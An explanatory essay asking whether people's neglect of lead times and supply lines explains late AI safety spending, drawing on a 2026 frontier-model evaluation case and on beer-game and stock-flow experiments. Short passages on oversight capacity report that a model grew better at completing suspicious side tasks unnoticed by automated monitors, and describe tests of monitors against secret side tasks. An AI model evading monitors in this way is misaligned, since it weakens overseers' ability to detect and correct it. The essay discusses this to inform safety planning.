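# Do Human Errors About Time Delays Explain Late Spending on AI Safety?

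## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and monitor them afterward. Several of the largest, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety frameworks, which are policies linking levels of model capability to required tests and safeguards. This work depends on specialists, test tasks and procedures that take months to put in place, and the models keep improving in the meantime. A developer that wants to be ready on time has to start before the need is obvious.

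Researchers have studied decisions with delayed effects in the laboratory since the 1980s. The best-known example is the beer game, a simulated supply chain in which players order goods that arrive after a delay. The MIT management scientist John Sterman used it to study the mistakes players make. If AI developers pay for testing and monitoring too late, similar mistakes could be the reason. It is still an open question whether developers do pay too late and, if so, whether these mistakes explain it.

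### A developer runs out of tests

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI research so much that present methods of assessing and reducing risk would stop working. Anthropic had built a set of hard programming and research tasks on which a low score was meant to show that a model fell short of that level.

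According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model saturated most of these automated tests, meaning that it scored so near the top that they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the dangerous level. On one task, it sped up a piece of low-level code 427-fold using an experimental software setup. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work.

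Anthropic fell back mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Eleven thought it unlikely that three months of better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. The company then contacted those five and concluded that none of the 16 really believed the model met the threshold.

The evaluation nonprofit METR examined this reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It noted that one of the five had never directly answered the key question. It also pointed out that the most sceptical answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, which is a weak basis for calling a risk very low. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public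 use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR was running short of hard tests too. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, then described the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated" in its next *Progress Report* (2026). The shortage made its estimates imprecise, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 hours (an afternoon's work) to 66 hours (more than a working week).

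METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, almost ten months after the January expansion, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

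### Stocks, flows, lead time and the supply line

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to the stock or drains it. Sterman's *All models are wrong* (2002) uses the example of a bathtub. The water is the stock, and the tap and the drain are the flows. The level rises whenever more water comes in than goes out, so it can keep rising while someone is closing the tap.

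The number of tasks in METR's task set is a stock, and additions and removals are its flows. The set began with 170 tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported adding 73 and removing 15, which brought the total to 170 + 73 − 15 = 228. Most of the removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit.

The total number of tasks is a poor measure of how much testing the set can still do. A task that every new model passes remains in the total but gives evaluators almost no information about those models. The useful part of the stock therefore shrinks as models improve, even if nobody deletes any tasks. METR increased its tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 and still had too few that the latest models failed. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and was using estimates for the rest.

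Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and having it in use. The ten months between METR's two updates are only a rough guide to it. The true figure could be longer, because METR was already working on longer tasks when it published in January, or shorter, because it may have used some of the new tasks before November. Still, lead time is on the order of months, which matters a great deal when what is being tested is growing exponentially.

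If time horizons double every $D$ days and a test takes $L$ days to build, then models will have time horizons $2^{L/D}$ times as long as today's when the test is finished. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about ten in 295 days, the gap between the two updates. With the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, the factor is a little under five. If evaluators design a test to be hard for today's best model, it will be too easy by the time they finish it, and they can't be sure how much harder to make it.

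The supply line is what a decision-maker has ordered or started but not yet received. Before January, METR's supply line included tasks it had written that had not yet passed its quality checks. Some later passed and became the additions in the new set. New staff still in training are also part of the supply line. Harder tests that a company has only said it intends to build are not, because no one has started the work.

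### What evaluation and oversight capacity consist of

Evaluation capacity is the people, tests, computing power and time available to find out what a model can do and tends to do. Anthropic had separate teams assess Opus 4.6 on biology, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research, and the last team was newly formed. Another team criticised their findings before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework decided which safeguards to require. The company also needed outsiders, including more than a dozen specialists who probed the model for help with biological weapons. In a separate trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours each on a planning exercise, some with the model's help and some with only the internet.

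Money can pay for such people, but a new team still has to learn from experience where models fail and how they exploit badly written tests. Tests also have a lead time. Someone has to write each task, build an environment for the model to work in, check the scoring and, ideally, time skilled people on the same task. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of labour. The people METR hires for this have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the pool of suitable people is not large.

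Having the models write the tests themselves would shorten the lead time a lot, and AI already helps with parts of the work. Anthropic used Claude to look through its test results, and the model found a rule violation that staff had previously found by reading transcripts. Designing a good test from scratch seems to be harder. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to propose new evaluations as part of its November update, and that its staff judged none of them useful.

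Computing power is the easiest component to get quickly, since a developer can move chips from other work, but it helps only if there are good tests to run. Moving chips also leaves fewer for training new models or serving customers, and evaluation uses a fair amount of computing power. For example, Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and ran each of its automated research tests 30 times.

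Time is the component of safety spending that a release date limits. In Anthropic's trial on reconstructing a dangerous virus, participants had two days when testing Claude Opus 4, four days for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that this might account for some of the differences in their scores. It also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing that same model. The company didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it would be one for a model with hidden aims.

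Oversight capacity is the people, tools and procedures available to monitor models in use and act on the findings. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has headings for monitoring methods, independent external assessors and the allocation of resources. Other AI models now do much of the monitoring. METR has tested this kind of monitoring by giving one model a secret side task and asking a second model to spot it, and reported that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

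A monitor that worked well last year can therefore be inadequate for this year's model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. Each new model may need a better monitor and new trials. The human side is slow as well. Somebody has to read the alerts, know which ones matter and have the authority to restrict the model, and a company that waits until an emergency to work out who that is may respond too late.

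### Three claims that people run together

The statement "AI companies don't spend enough on safety, soon enough, because people are bad at thinking about delays" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that capacity is too small. It compares the stock of capacity with the need for it at one moment, and it can be true for reasons unrelated to timing. A company might start early but build too little, or build tests that turn out not to measure what it cares about. The Opus 4.6 case supports this claim for one job. Anthropic's automated tests could not rule out the dangerous level, and METR did not think the survey could either.

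The claim that the company started too late is separate and needs evidence of when the work began, how long it took and when the company needed the result. A shortfall in February 2026 doesn't provide that evidence.

The third claim is that work started late because decision-makers overlooked the lead time. Only this claim describes delay-blindness, which here means any failure to allow for lead time or for the supply line when deciding how much to invest and when. The two failures can have opposite effects. A manager who forgets that training takes six months will hire too late, while one who forgets the twenty people already in training will hire too many.

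Lateness alone does not show why a company spent late. The company may have delayed knowingly, or it may have misjudged how soon it would need the capacity. Cotra's own forecast illustrates the second case. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, but by early March considered that much too low. An evaluator who relied on that forecast would have aimed too low even after allowing a full ten months to build new tests. Better attention to lead times would not have prevented this, because the mistake would have been about the speed of progress rather than the delay.

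It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic, before February, had allowed for the months that replacement tests would take. People at the company evidently expected the shortfall. In the system card for Opus 4.5, the previous model, Anthropic had warned that confidently ruling out the dangerous levels was becoming harder. It had also promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every more capable model, so that it would not have to depend on such judgements.

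### What counts as late, and what counts as reactive

Capacity is late if it arrives after it is needed for a model, which happens when $s + L > n$, where $s$ is the date work starts, $L$ is the lead time, and $n$ is the date the capacity is needed. For a test meant to inform a release, $n$ is the date of the release decision. For monitoring, $n$ is the first day anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff.

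Anthropic's lead time is unknown, but if we use METR's ten months in its place, the test gives a latest starting date of around April 2025 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 came out only two and a half months before Opus 4.6, so harder tests begun in response to the warning in Opus 4.5's system card would have missed the deadline by a wide margin. This shows lateness only if Anthropic had no adequate substitute. Anthropic could answer that expert judgement and the sabotage report were its substitute, and the disagreement would then be over how good they were.

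Spending is reactive if an observed shortfall or incident prompts it, rather than a forecast need. Cybersecurity testing is a fairly clear example. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, so they could no longer track progress, and that the company was now prioritising investment in harder evaluations and better monitoring for misuse. This appears reactive, though the work may have begun well before the announcement. Anthropic's new tests of how the model handles harmful requests are a closer call. The company developed them because the older tests were nearing saturation, so it acted on a visible trend before those tests had stopped working, which is not reactive under this definition.

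Reactive spending can be on time. If a fix takes a week and the next model is three months away, waiting for the fault to show does little harm. Spending based on a forecast can also be late, if the forecast is wrong or the work overruns.

There are three main explanations for spending that is late or reactive:

- **Overlooked delay:** decision-makers plan as if capacity would be available soon after they pay for it, or lose track of what is already on the way.
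- **Competition:** they know how long the work takes, but expect to lose ground to rivals if they divert money, staff or time to it first.
- **Deliberate waiting:** they know how long the work takes and judge that later spending will buy more, because they will understand the models and the dangers better by then.

All three could affect the same company, but they differ in what would change its behaviour. For example, telling managers how long a test takes to build should lead them to start earlier only if they had been overlooking that delay.

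## The beer game: what players did and the rule that describes it

The claim that people overlook delays rests on experiments in which the researcher knows the exact length of each delay and what a good decision would have been. Jay Forrester of MIT devised the beer game in the late 1950s to teach management students, and tens of thousands of people have played it since, according to Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which *Management Science* published in 1989, turned the game into an experiment by recording players' orders and working out how much attention each player had paid to goods already on the way. Sterman called the players' mistakes misperceptions of feedback, meaning that people acted as if there were no delays and their own earlier decisions had no effects.

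### How the game works

Four players run a supply chain for one brand of beer. The retailer sells to customers and orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor orders from the factory, which brews the beer. In each simulated week, a player receives any beer that arrives, fills incoming orders as far as stock allows, and then makes their only decision, which is how much to order.

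Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel back down, so a retailer, wholesaler or distributor waits at least four weeks for beer, and the factory waits three. The wait is longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The team tries to minimize its total cost.

The game starts in balance, with each player holding 12 cases in stock and customers buying four cases a week. From week 5 until the end, customers buy eight cases a week. No player knows about the increase in advance, and only the retailer sees it happen. The players may not talk to each other, though they sit around the same board and can see each other's stock. Sterman told players the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that they wouldn't run down their stock as the end approached. Each player put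 $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest cost won it.

Over four years, 192 business executives and MIT students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, played in 48 of these games. The players kept records by hand and made many errors in them, so Sterman analysed only the 11 games (44 players) with reliable records. The games with bad records tended to have the wildest swings and highest costs, so this sample leans slightly toward the better players.

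### What the players did

The average team's costs were $2,028. In a computer simulation Sterman ran, all four positions followed a simple ordering rule, using no more information than the human players had, and the team's costs were $204. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sterman searched for the settings of the rule that did best against this particular pattern of demand, which no player could have done. Still, that advantage is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

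The teams also failed in much the same way. Stock ran down at the retailer first, then at the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory. Players raised their orders as their stock fell and kept them high while they owed beer to their customers. The backlog reached 35 cases on average, usually between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, stock climbed to an average peak of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30, and players cut their orders sharply. These swings had an average period of 21 weeks, although customers had changed their buying only once.

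The swings also grew at each stage up the chain. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but retailers' orders peaked at 15 on average, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. Factory orders rose by 28 cases in response to a four-case rise in customer demand. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 and factories' in week 20, long after demand had changed.

Some of that lateness was unavoidable. A retailer who doubles the weekly order as soon as demand doubles still waits four weeks for the extra beer. During those weeks, customers order eight cases a week and only four arrive. The shortfall reaches 16 cases, and the retailer has 12 in stock, so it ends up owing customers four. To refill the stock, the retailer then has to order more than customers are buying, so the supplier sees a bigger jump in orders than the retailer did.

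In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman simulated a manufacturer that fully accounted for the goods it had in production. When customer orders rose by 20%, the manufacturer still had to increase production starts by more than 42% at the peak before settling smoothly at the new level. Late peaks and exaggerated orders are therefore normal in any system with delays, however good its managers are, but repeated overshooting is a sign of error.

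### The ordering rule

Sterman described the players' decisions with a rule that uses only things a player could see or guess:

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; L_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, SL_t)\bigr)$$

Here $O_t$ is the order the player places in week $t$, which can't fall below zero because players can't send beer back. $L_t$ is the expected loss from stock, which is the number of cases the player expects the next customer down the chain to order. Sterman assumed that players adjust this expectation gradually as new orders come in. A player who ordered $L_t$ each week would only be replacing the stock they expect to lose.

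The rest of the formula corrects the stock. $S_t$ is the beer in stock, minus any beer owed, and $SL_t$ is the supply line, here the beer on order. The supply-line weight, $\beta$, is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. $S'$ is the player's target for the total of the stock and that fraction of the supply line. The correction speed, $\alpha$, is the fraction of the perceived shortfall from this target that the player orders each week.

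If $\beta$ is 1, the player counts an order from the moment they place it, but if $\beta$ is 0, they in effect forget it until the beer arrives. Sterman compared the second case to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes until the first one arrives.

For each player, Sterman searched for the values that best reproduced that player's orders. On average the fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders, and it explained less than half for only six of the 44. Sterman also ran the game with each player replaced by their fitted rule, which removed the random ups and downs in their ordering. Costs fell by only about 5%, so the high costs came mostly from how players consistently weighed stock and supply line rather than from erratic decisions.

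The best value for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in this game is 1. The players averaged 0.26 for $\alpha$ and 0.34 for $\beta$. Only five players (11%) accounted for more than two-thirds of their supply line. For about a third of all players, the estimate of $\beta$ was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Players also seem to have underestimated the delay itself. Sterman estimated from their targets that they wanted about 8.4 cases on order. With a four-week wait, a player needs 16 cases on order to receive four a week and 32 to receive eight. Unlike neglecting the supply line, this mistake leads players to order too little.

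By the same calculation, players seem to have aimed to hold about 14 cases in stock, close to the 12 they started with. They probably treated the opening stock as normal instead of working out what level would cost least. Both estimates from this calculation are shaky because it explained only 9% of the differences between players' targets. The evidence that players neglected the supply line is much stronger.

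### Two factories

Sterman compared two factory players, from teams named Grizzly and Suds. The Grizzly player had an $\alpha$ of 0.65 and a $\beta$ of 0, so each week the player ordered about two-thirds of any shortfall without counting what was already in production.

Suppose this factory is 20 cases short of its target. The player orders 13 extra cases in the first week. Nothing arrives for three weeks, so the player still sees a shortfall of 20 cases in the second and third weeks and orders another 13 each time. That makes 39 extra cases to fill a gap of 20. With the same $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ of 1, the player would order 13 cases, then about five, then about two, or roughly 19 in total.

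In the real game, the Grizzly distributor's orders rose from four cases a week to 20. The factory ran out of beer, and the factory's player ordered 50 cases a week in weeks 18 and 19. Beer from those orders kept arriving after the player had cut back, and the factory's stock climbed to 69 cases. By then the distributor also had too much beer and was ordering only about five cases a week, so the factory ended the game with a large stock and little demand for it.

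The Suds factory had a more difficult customer, a distributor whose orders peaked at 50 cases a week. The factory's player, who had an $\alpha$ of 0.35 and a $\beta$ of about 1, started cutting orders before the backlog peaked because enough beer to clear it was already on the way. The Suds factory's orders rose only 85% as much as its distributor's, while the Grizzly factory's rose almost three times as much as its distributor's.

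The Suds player also corrected shortfalls more slowly, which alone would have calmed the swings somewhat. But slow correction mainly helps players who ignore the supply line, because a player who counts all of it can safely order the whole shortfall at once.

### Why players blamed the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had been buying. Most drew a wave in which demand climbed to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Factory players and distributors tended to draw the biggest waves. Many players were shocked to learn that demand had risen once and then stayed constant, and some refused to believe it.

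The players' guess was reasonable given what they could see. The orders reaching a factory did surge and then collapse, but the factory player couldn't easily tell that the distributor was ordering more partly because the factory had failed to deliver. Few players suggested that their own decisions had caused the trouble.

This belief makes the mistake hard to unlearn. Players who blame fickle customers for the swings will try to forecast demand better next time. Sterman pointed out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. Ordering too much again causes another surge and collapse, which looks like more proof that customers are fickle.

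People learn about delays when the result comes quickly and they can tell who caused it. Sterman noted in the later account that hardly anyone gets scalded in their own shower twice. In business, the consequences often take so long to appear that the person who made the decision has moved to another job.

### Players who knew what customers would buy

In the beer game, prices never change, each supplier has one customer and the factory can brew any amount. Players therefore had no reason to order extra to get a bulk discount, buy before prices rose or compete with other buyers for a scarce product, as real businesses sometimes do. But Sterman's players may still have had a good reason to overorder. They did not know what demand would be, and someone who sees orders double might sensibly prepare for them to double again.

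Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by telling 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would buy between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. They left this written on the board throughout the game. The students played on computers, which ruled out bookkeeping errors.

The swings still grew along the chain. Orders varied more at the supplier than at its customer in 82% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. All 44 students gave the supply line less weight than the stock. On average, a student ordered 0.24 fewer cases for each additional case in stock, but only 0.03 fewer for each additional case already on order. Their ratio corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.13, even lower than Sterman's average.

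Croson and Donohue then ran the game with another 44 students and showed everyone a chart of the stock at all four positions. The swings became smaller, mostly at the distributor and the factory, but 42 of the 44 still underweighted the supply line.

These experiments also partly address the complaint that Sterman's players had only a dollar at stake. Sterman replied that larger rewards had often failed to improve performance in other experiments. Croson and Donohue paid each student $5 plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended on the team's costs, and the error persisted. But $20 is tiny next to what a company can lose, so this doesn't settle how people behave when a great deal is at stake.

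Professionals seem to make the same error as students. In an informal version of the game run by Croson and Donohue, 20 logistics professionals also underweighted the supply line. Many already knew the game, which should have helped them, though they also played without pay.

### Players who were told the best rule

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012) made the game about as easy as it can be. Customers bought four cases every week, which the researchers announced and kept on every player's screen. There was no time limit, and all the players passed a quiz on the rules. They began with no stock and exactly the right amount of beer on the way. If all four players had ordered four cases every week, the game would have cost them nothing.

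The researchers ran this version and three variations, with 40 people in each. In the first variation, they announced the best ordering rule, which is to order enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed target. In the second, they also replaced three of the four players with computer programs that followed the rule. In the third, they announced no rule but started each player with 12 cases of stock. The table leaves out the most extreme teams, as Croson and colleagues did in their main analysis.

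| Version of the game | Median $\beta$ | Median spread of orders (standard deviation, in cases) | Median team cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand constant and announced | 0.08 | 15.7 | $9,151 |
| Best rule also announced | 0.10 | 5.4 | $3,396 |
| Best rule announced, three automated partners | 0.14 | 1.7 | $47 |
| No rule announced, 12 cases of starting stock | 0.24 | 3.8 | $1,890 |

All three changes reduced the swings, but none raised $\beta$ by a statistically significant amount, and it stayed far below 1 in every version. Even players who had just been told to count their outstanding orders mostly failed to count them.

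This suggests that information may not do much to correct the error. If managers at an AI developer were overlooking how long tests take to build, telling them might change less than one would expect. An alternative is to automate the calculation, and Croson and Donohue thought their results supported the use of automated ordering systems.

A different explanation for the swings is that players distrust their teammates and may order extra because they expect them to do something foolish. Several players in the easy version said so afterward. One factory player complained that teammates' orders had jumped from 6 to 200 and back to 4.

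Distrust seems to matter, since the swings shrank when players knew that their partners would follow the best rule, but it can't explain all of the behaviour. In the basic version, 72% of players ordered something other than four cases before anything unexpected had happened to them. With automated partners, whom they had no reason to distrust, 69% still did. Sterman had also found the same neglect of the supply line in an investment experiment with only one player.

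Croson and colleagues thought the improvement might have come from calmer reactions to shortages. The median $\alpha$ fell from 0.47 in the basic version to between 0.24 and 0.28 in the others, though the statistical evidence for this drop is weak. Players who neglect the supply line do less harm if they react slowly. Similarly, a buffer of stock probably helps because players who still have beer to sell are less likely to panic.

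### Players who hoarded

A minority of players made a mistake that Sterman's rule describes badly. On the most extreme team playing the easy version, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases a week, but the wholesaler's orders reached 30,000. The rule, which assumes a fixed target, explained almost none of that wholesaler's behaviour.

Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, explained how orders can grow out of control like this. When a supplier runs short, deliveries slow down, and the customer keeps more beer on order to cover the longer wait. The extra orders put the supplier further behind, so the wait grows and the customer orders still more. Dogan and Sterman call this phantom ordering, because the orders no longer reflect what anyone needs.

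Phantom ordering can be sensible when several customers compete for a limited supply and each expects to receive only part of what it orders. In the beer game each supplier serves only one customer, so phantom ordering never helps. Yet Sterman and Dogan (2015) found in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* that 20% of players hoarded or placed phantom orders, although demand was constant and everyone knew it.

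They suggested that hoarding is an old human response to scarcity that stress can set off, but the experiment did not test where the urge comes from. In *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, Sterman compared the players' hoarding to the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when pictures of empty shelves led to more panic buying.

Hoarders notice that the wait has grown and order more in response, which makes it longer still. The estimates of $\beta$ might therefore be too low, since hoarding could look like neglect of the supply line when the rule has a fixed target. Dogan and Sterman checked this by letting the target for beer on order grow with the expected wait. Most players still had an estimated $\beta$ well below 1. Croson and colleagues report that allowing for hoarding did not significantly improve the fit for about 80% of players.

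These studies are not fully independent, because they share an author, a design and probably many of the same players. Dogan and Sterman analysed 240 people in total, and the median $\beta$ was 0.16. Only nine of the 240 ordered the correct four cases every week.

### Whether the board causes the error

Another objection is that the game hides information players need. Schaffernicht pointed out in *Modifying the Beer Game to make its dynamic structure more salient* that the standard record sheet has columns for stock, backlog and orders placed, but none for when an order should arrive. Psychologists have found that people notice changes more easily than levels, and the board and the sheet mostly show levels. On this view, players might do much better with better materials.

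Schaffernicht tried out a new record sheet with 12 business students in three teams. The students were supposed to write down when they expected each order to arrive, and to plot orders, stock and costs every week. Only seven recorded their expected deliveries. All seven realised there was a delay, but most thought it was three weeks or less, and none ended up with the correct figure of four weeks.

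Players found this hard to correct during the game because suppliers kept running out, so deliveries often matched neither what a player expected nor what the player had ordered four weeks before. The students said afterward that they had known about the delay in principle, but it had hardly influenced their orders once deliveries began to fall short. At least one team produced the usual swings.

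This trial can't show that presentation makes no difference, because it was very small, half of the students made repeated mistakes on the complicated new sheet, and they got through only 23 weeks in three hours. The computer experiments are better evidence against the objection. Players didn't have to keep records by hand, and some were told explicitly to count their outstanding orders, yet they still gave those orders little weight. Sterman reported that players in many similar experiments ignored the supply line even though it was in plain view.

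But those experiments did not test Schaffernicht's idea of drawing attention to changes and to the timing of each delivery. Schaffernicht proposed a computer version in which players could follow each order on its way to them, as online shoppers track a parcel. This version would be a fairer test of how much of the error comes from the display.

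## Experiments on accumulation, capacity investment and staffing

Players in the beer game order goods that sell within weeks, whereas a factory or a trained team lasts for years, so anyone who builds too much is left with the excess for a long time. Building capacity also tends to use up existing capacity, because factories have to make the machines for other factories and experienced staff have to train new staff. Experiments on investment, hiring and natural resources have some of these features, so they are closer than the beer game to a company's decisions about building a team.

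People who neglect the supply line end up with too much stock, so this error can't by itself explain why AI developers would add too little capacity too late.

### One player, no rivals and nothing hidden

Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, put one person in charge of the whole industry that makes machines and factories for an economy. Each turn stood for two years, and the player decided only how much new capacity to order. The industry sold to makers of consumer goods but also had to build its own equipment, so ordering more capacity added to the demand that existing capacity had to meet.

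The 49 players included MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents. The screen showed every quantity in the model, including the equipment on order, and players could study a graph of the game so far and think for as long as they liked. They had no competitors and no teammates to distrust.

The game started in balance, with a capacity of 500 units. Makers of consumer goods ordered 450 units a turn, and the industry ordered the other 50 to replace the tenth of its own equipment that wore out each turn. On the third turn, the consumer goods makers' orders rose to 500 and stayed there. The player's score was the average gap between capacity and the production needed, with excess counted as heavily as shortage, so lower scores were better.

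The best possible score was 19. A player had to order heavily immediately and then stop to get it, so that capacity peaked at 630 units and the industry was back in balance five turns after the increase. The players averaged 591, which is 31 times the best possible score, or about 23 times if we leave out one player whose capacity passed 27,000. The best player scored 78. Only four of the 49 restored balance within the 36 turns.

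One typical player reacted to the increase by ordering 150 units. That order joined the queue of unfilled orders, so the industry seemed to need more capacity, and the player's orders climbed to 500 units a turn. Around year 15 capacity overtook demand and the queue disappeared, but equipment ordered earlier kept arriving until capacity exceeded 1,600 units. The player then ordered nothing for years while the excess wore out, let capacity fall too far, and set off a second cycle as large as the first.

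The same type of ordering rule that Sterman fitted to the beer game explained 85% of the variance in these investment decisions. On average, players ordered 55% of any shortfall in capacity each turn but made up only 40% of a shortfall in the supply line. That gives a $\beta$ of roughly 0.7, which looks much better than in the beer game. But a few very high estimates pull the average up, and in 27 of the 49 games the weight on the supply line was zero or not significantly different from zero.

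Sterman then simulated the average player's rule in a simpler model, where the player's orders affected neither demand nor delivery times. Capacity moved quickly to its new level without cycling. Imperfect attention to the supply line therefore did little harm unless players also overlooked how their own orders affected demand. Many players were surprised that ordering more capacity seemed to widen the shortage, and then shocked when demand collapsed just as their capacity caught up.

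### Bathtubs and department stores

Even a good economist would struggle to work out the best plan in the investment game, so researchers looked for the simplest problem that people still get wrong. They found that many people can't infer how a stock changes from its inflow and outflow, an error they call stock-flow failure.

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed MIT graduate students a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. The outflow was constant and the inflow followed a simple pattern. Sterman reported that only 36% got it right under generous marking. Many of the others drew a water level with the same zigzag shape as the flow.

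This could just mean that people are bad at drawing graphs, so Sterman devised a task that needs no drawing. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave it to 173 graduate students at MIT, all of whom had studied calculus. A graph showed how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. If $I_t$ people enter and $O_t$ leave in minute $t$, the number in the store, $S_t$, is

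$$S_t = S_{t-1} + I_t - O_t$$

Participants can answer from the graph without doing this sum 30 times. More people entered than left until minute 13, where the two lines cross, and after that the reverse was true, so the store was fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end, because the net loss after minute 13 was clearly larger than the net gain before it.

Around 95% of the students could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin, although the store kept filling for another five minutes.

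Cronin and colleagues tried several ways to make the task easier. The table compares the percentage of people who answered correctly with and without each change.

| Change to the task | When was the store fullest? | When was it emptiest? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph covers 12 minutes instead of 30 | 44% → 52% | 31% → 41% |
| Table or text instead of a graph | 61% → 51% | 48% → 44% |
| Bars instead of lines | 52% → 69% | 41% → 55% |
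| Bathtub or moving cars instead of a store | 22% → 31% | 17% → 31% |
| Permission to leave early if correct | 19% → 16% | 22% → 13% |
| Warm-up exercise | 8% → 27% | 16% → 38% |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. But some of the groups were small (only 13 people saw the bathtub version), so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Bars and the warm-up exercise may well have helped a bit.

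The most worrying result came from the warm-up exercise, in which 37 students had to work out how many people were in a store after each of the first five minutes. The store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. Almost half of the students got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

Feedback didn't produce quick learning either. Cronin and colleagues told 32 students which of their answers were wrong and let them try again for up to an hour. Students who had missed the first question were no more likely to get it right on their second attempt than they had been on their first. After six attempts, more than 80% had the right answers, but some may have found them by eliminating wrong minutes one by one.

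Cronin and Gonzalez, in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems*, also changed the store into a bank account and told some students that the researchers would compare their results with those of other top universities. Neither change helped, but the shape of the graph affected which mistakes people made. When the two lines ran parallel, so that there was no widest gap to choose by mistake, 56% of people said the answer could not be determined, compared with about 11% on the original graph.

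In another experiment by Cronin and colleagues, 282 students each saw one of eight pairs of inflow and outflow and drew the number of people in the store. Just over half drew the correct shape, and 71% of the incorrect drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock rises and falls with the flow into it. A manager who reasons this way would expect a team to start growing as soon as recruitment picks up, even if more people are still leaving than joining.

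### Whether the task causes the error

Some psychologists think these puzzles make people look worse than they are. Fischer and Degen argue in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* that numbers and graphs lead people to pick out individual figures and calculate with them instead of thinking about the overall pattern.

They tested this by asking some questions in words. One described a bath that had been filling for ten minutes despite a leaking drain, and asked what to do with the tap to keep the water at its present level. Of the people who got this question, 98% correctly said to close the tap slightly. The success rate was 90% for a question about savings in a piggy bank and 70% for one about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

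Fischer and Degen also found that people who understood a problem sometimes couldn't draw the answer. When they asked people to draw an inflow equal to the outflow, 22% drew two separate parallel lines instead of two lines in the same place. The success rate on a written version of the store task rose from 40% to 80% when the text included the number of people inside at the start (32), although this fact doesn't affect the answer. Only 30 people took part in this comparison.

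Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, kept the original graph and changed only the questions. When they asked 148 American adults at which minutes the store was fullest and emptiest, 20% were right about the fullest and 16% about the emptiest. When they asked whether the number of people in the store was rising, falling or stable, 57% were right about the period before minute 14 and 77% about the period after it.

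Cronin and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Participants did no better with tables or written descriptions than with graphs, so trouble with reading graphs can't be the whole explanation. Fischer and Degen reply that those versions were still full of numbers, and that people can find the busiest minute for arrivals just by looking for the largest number.

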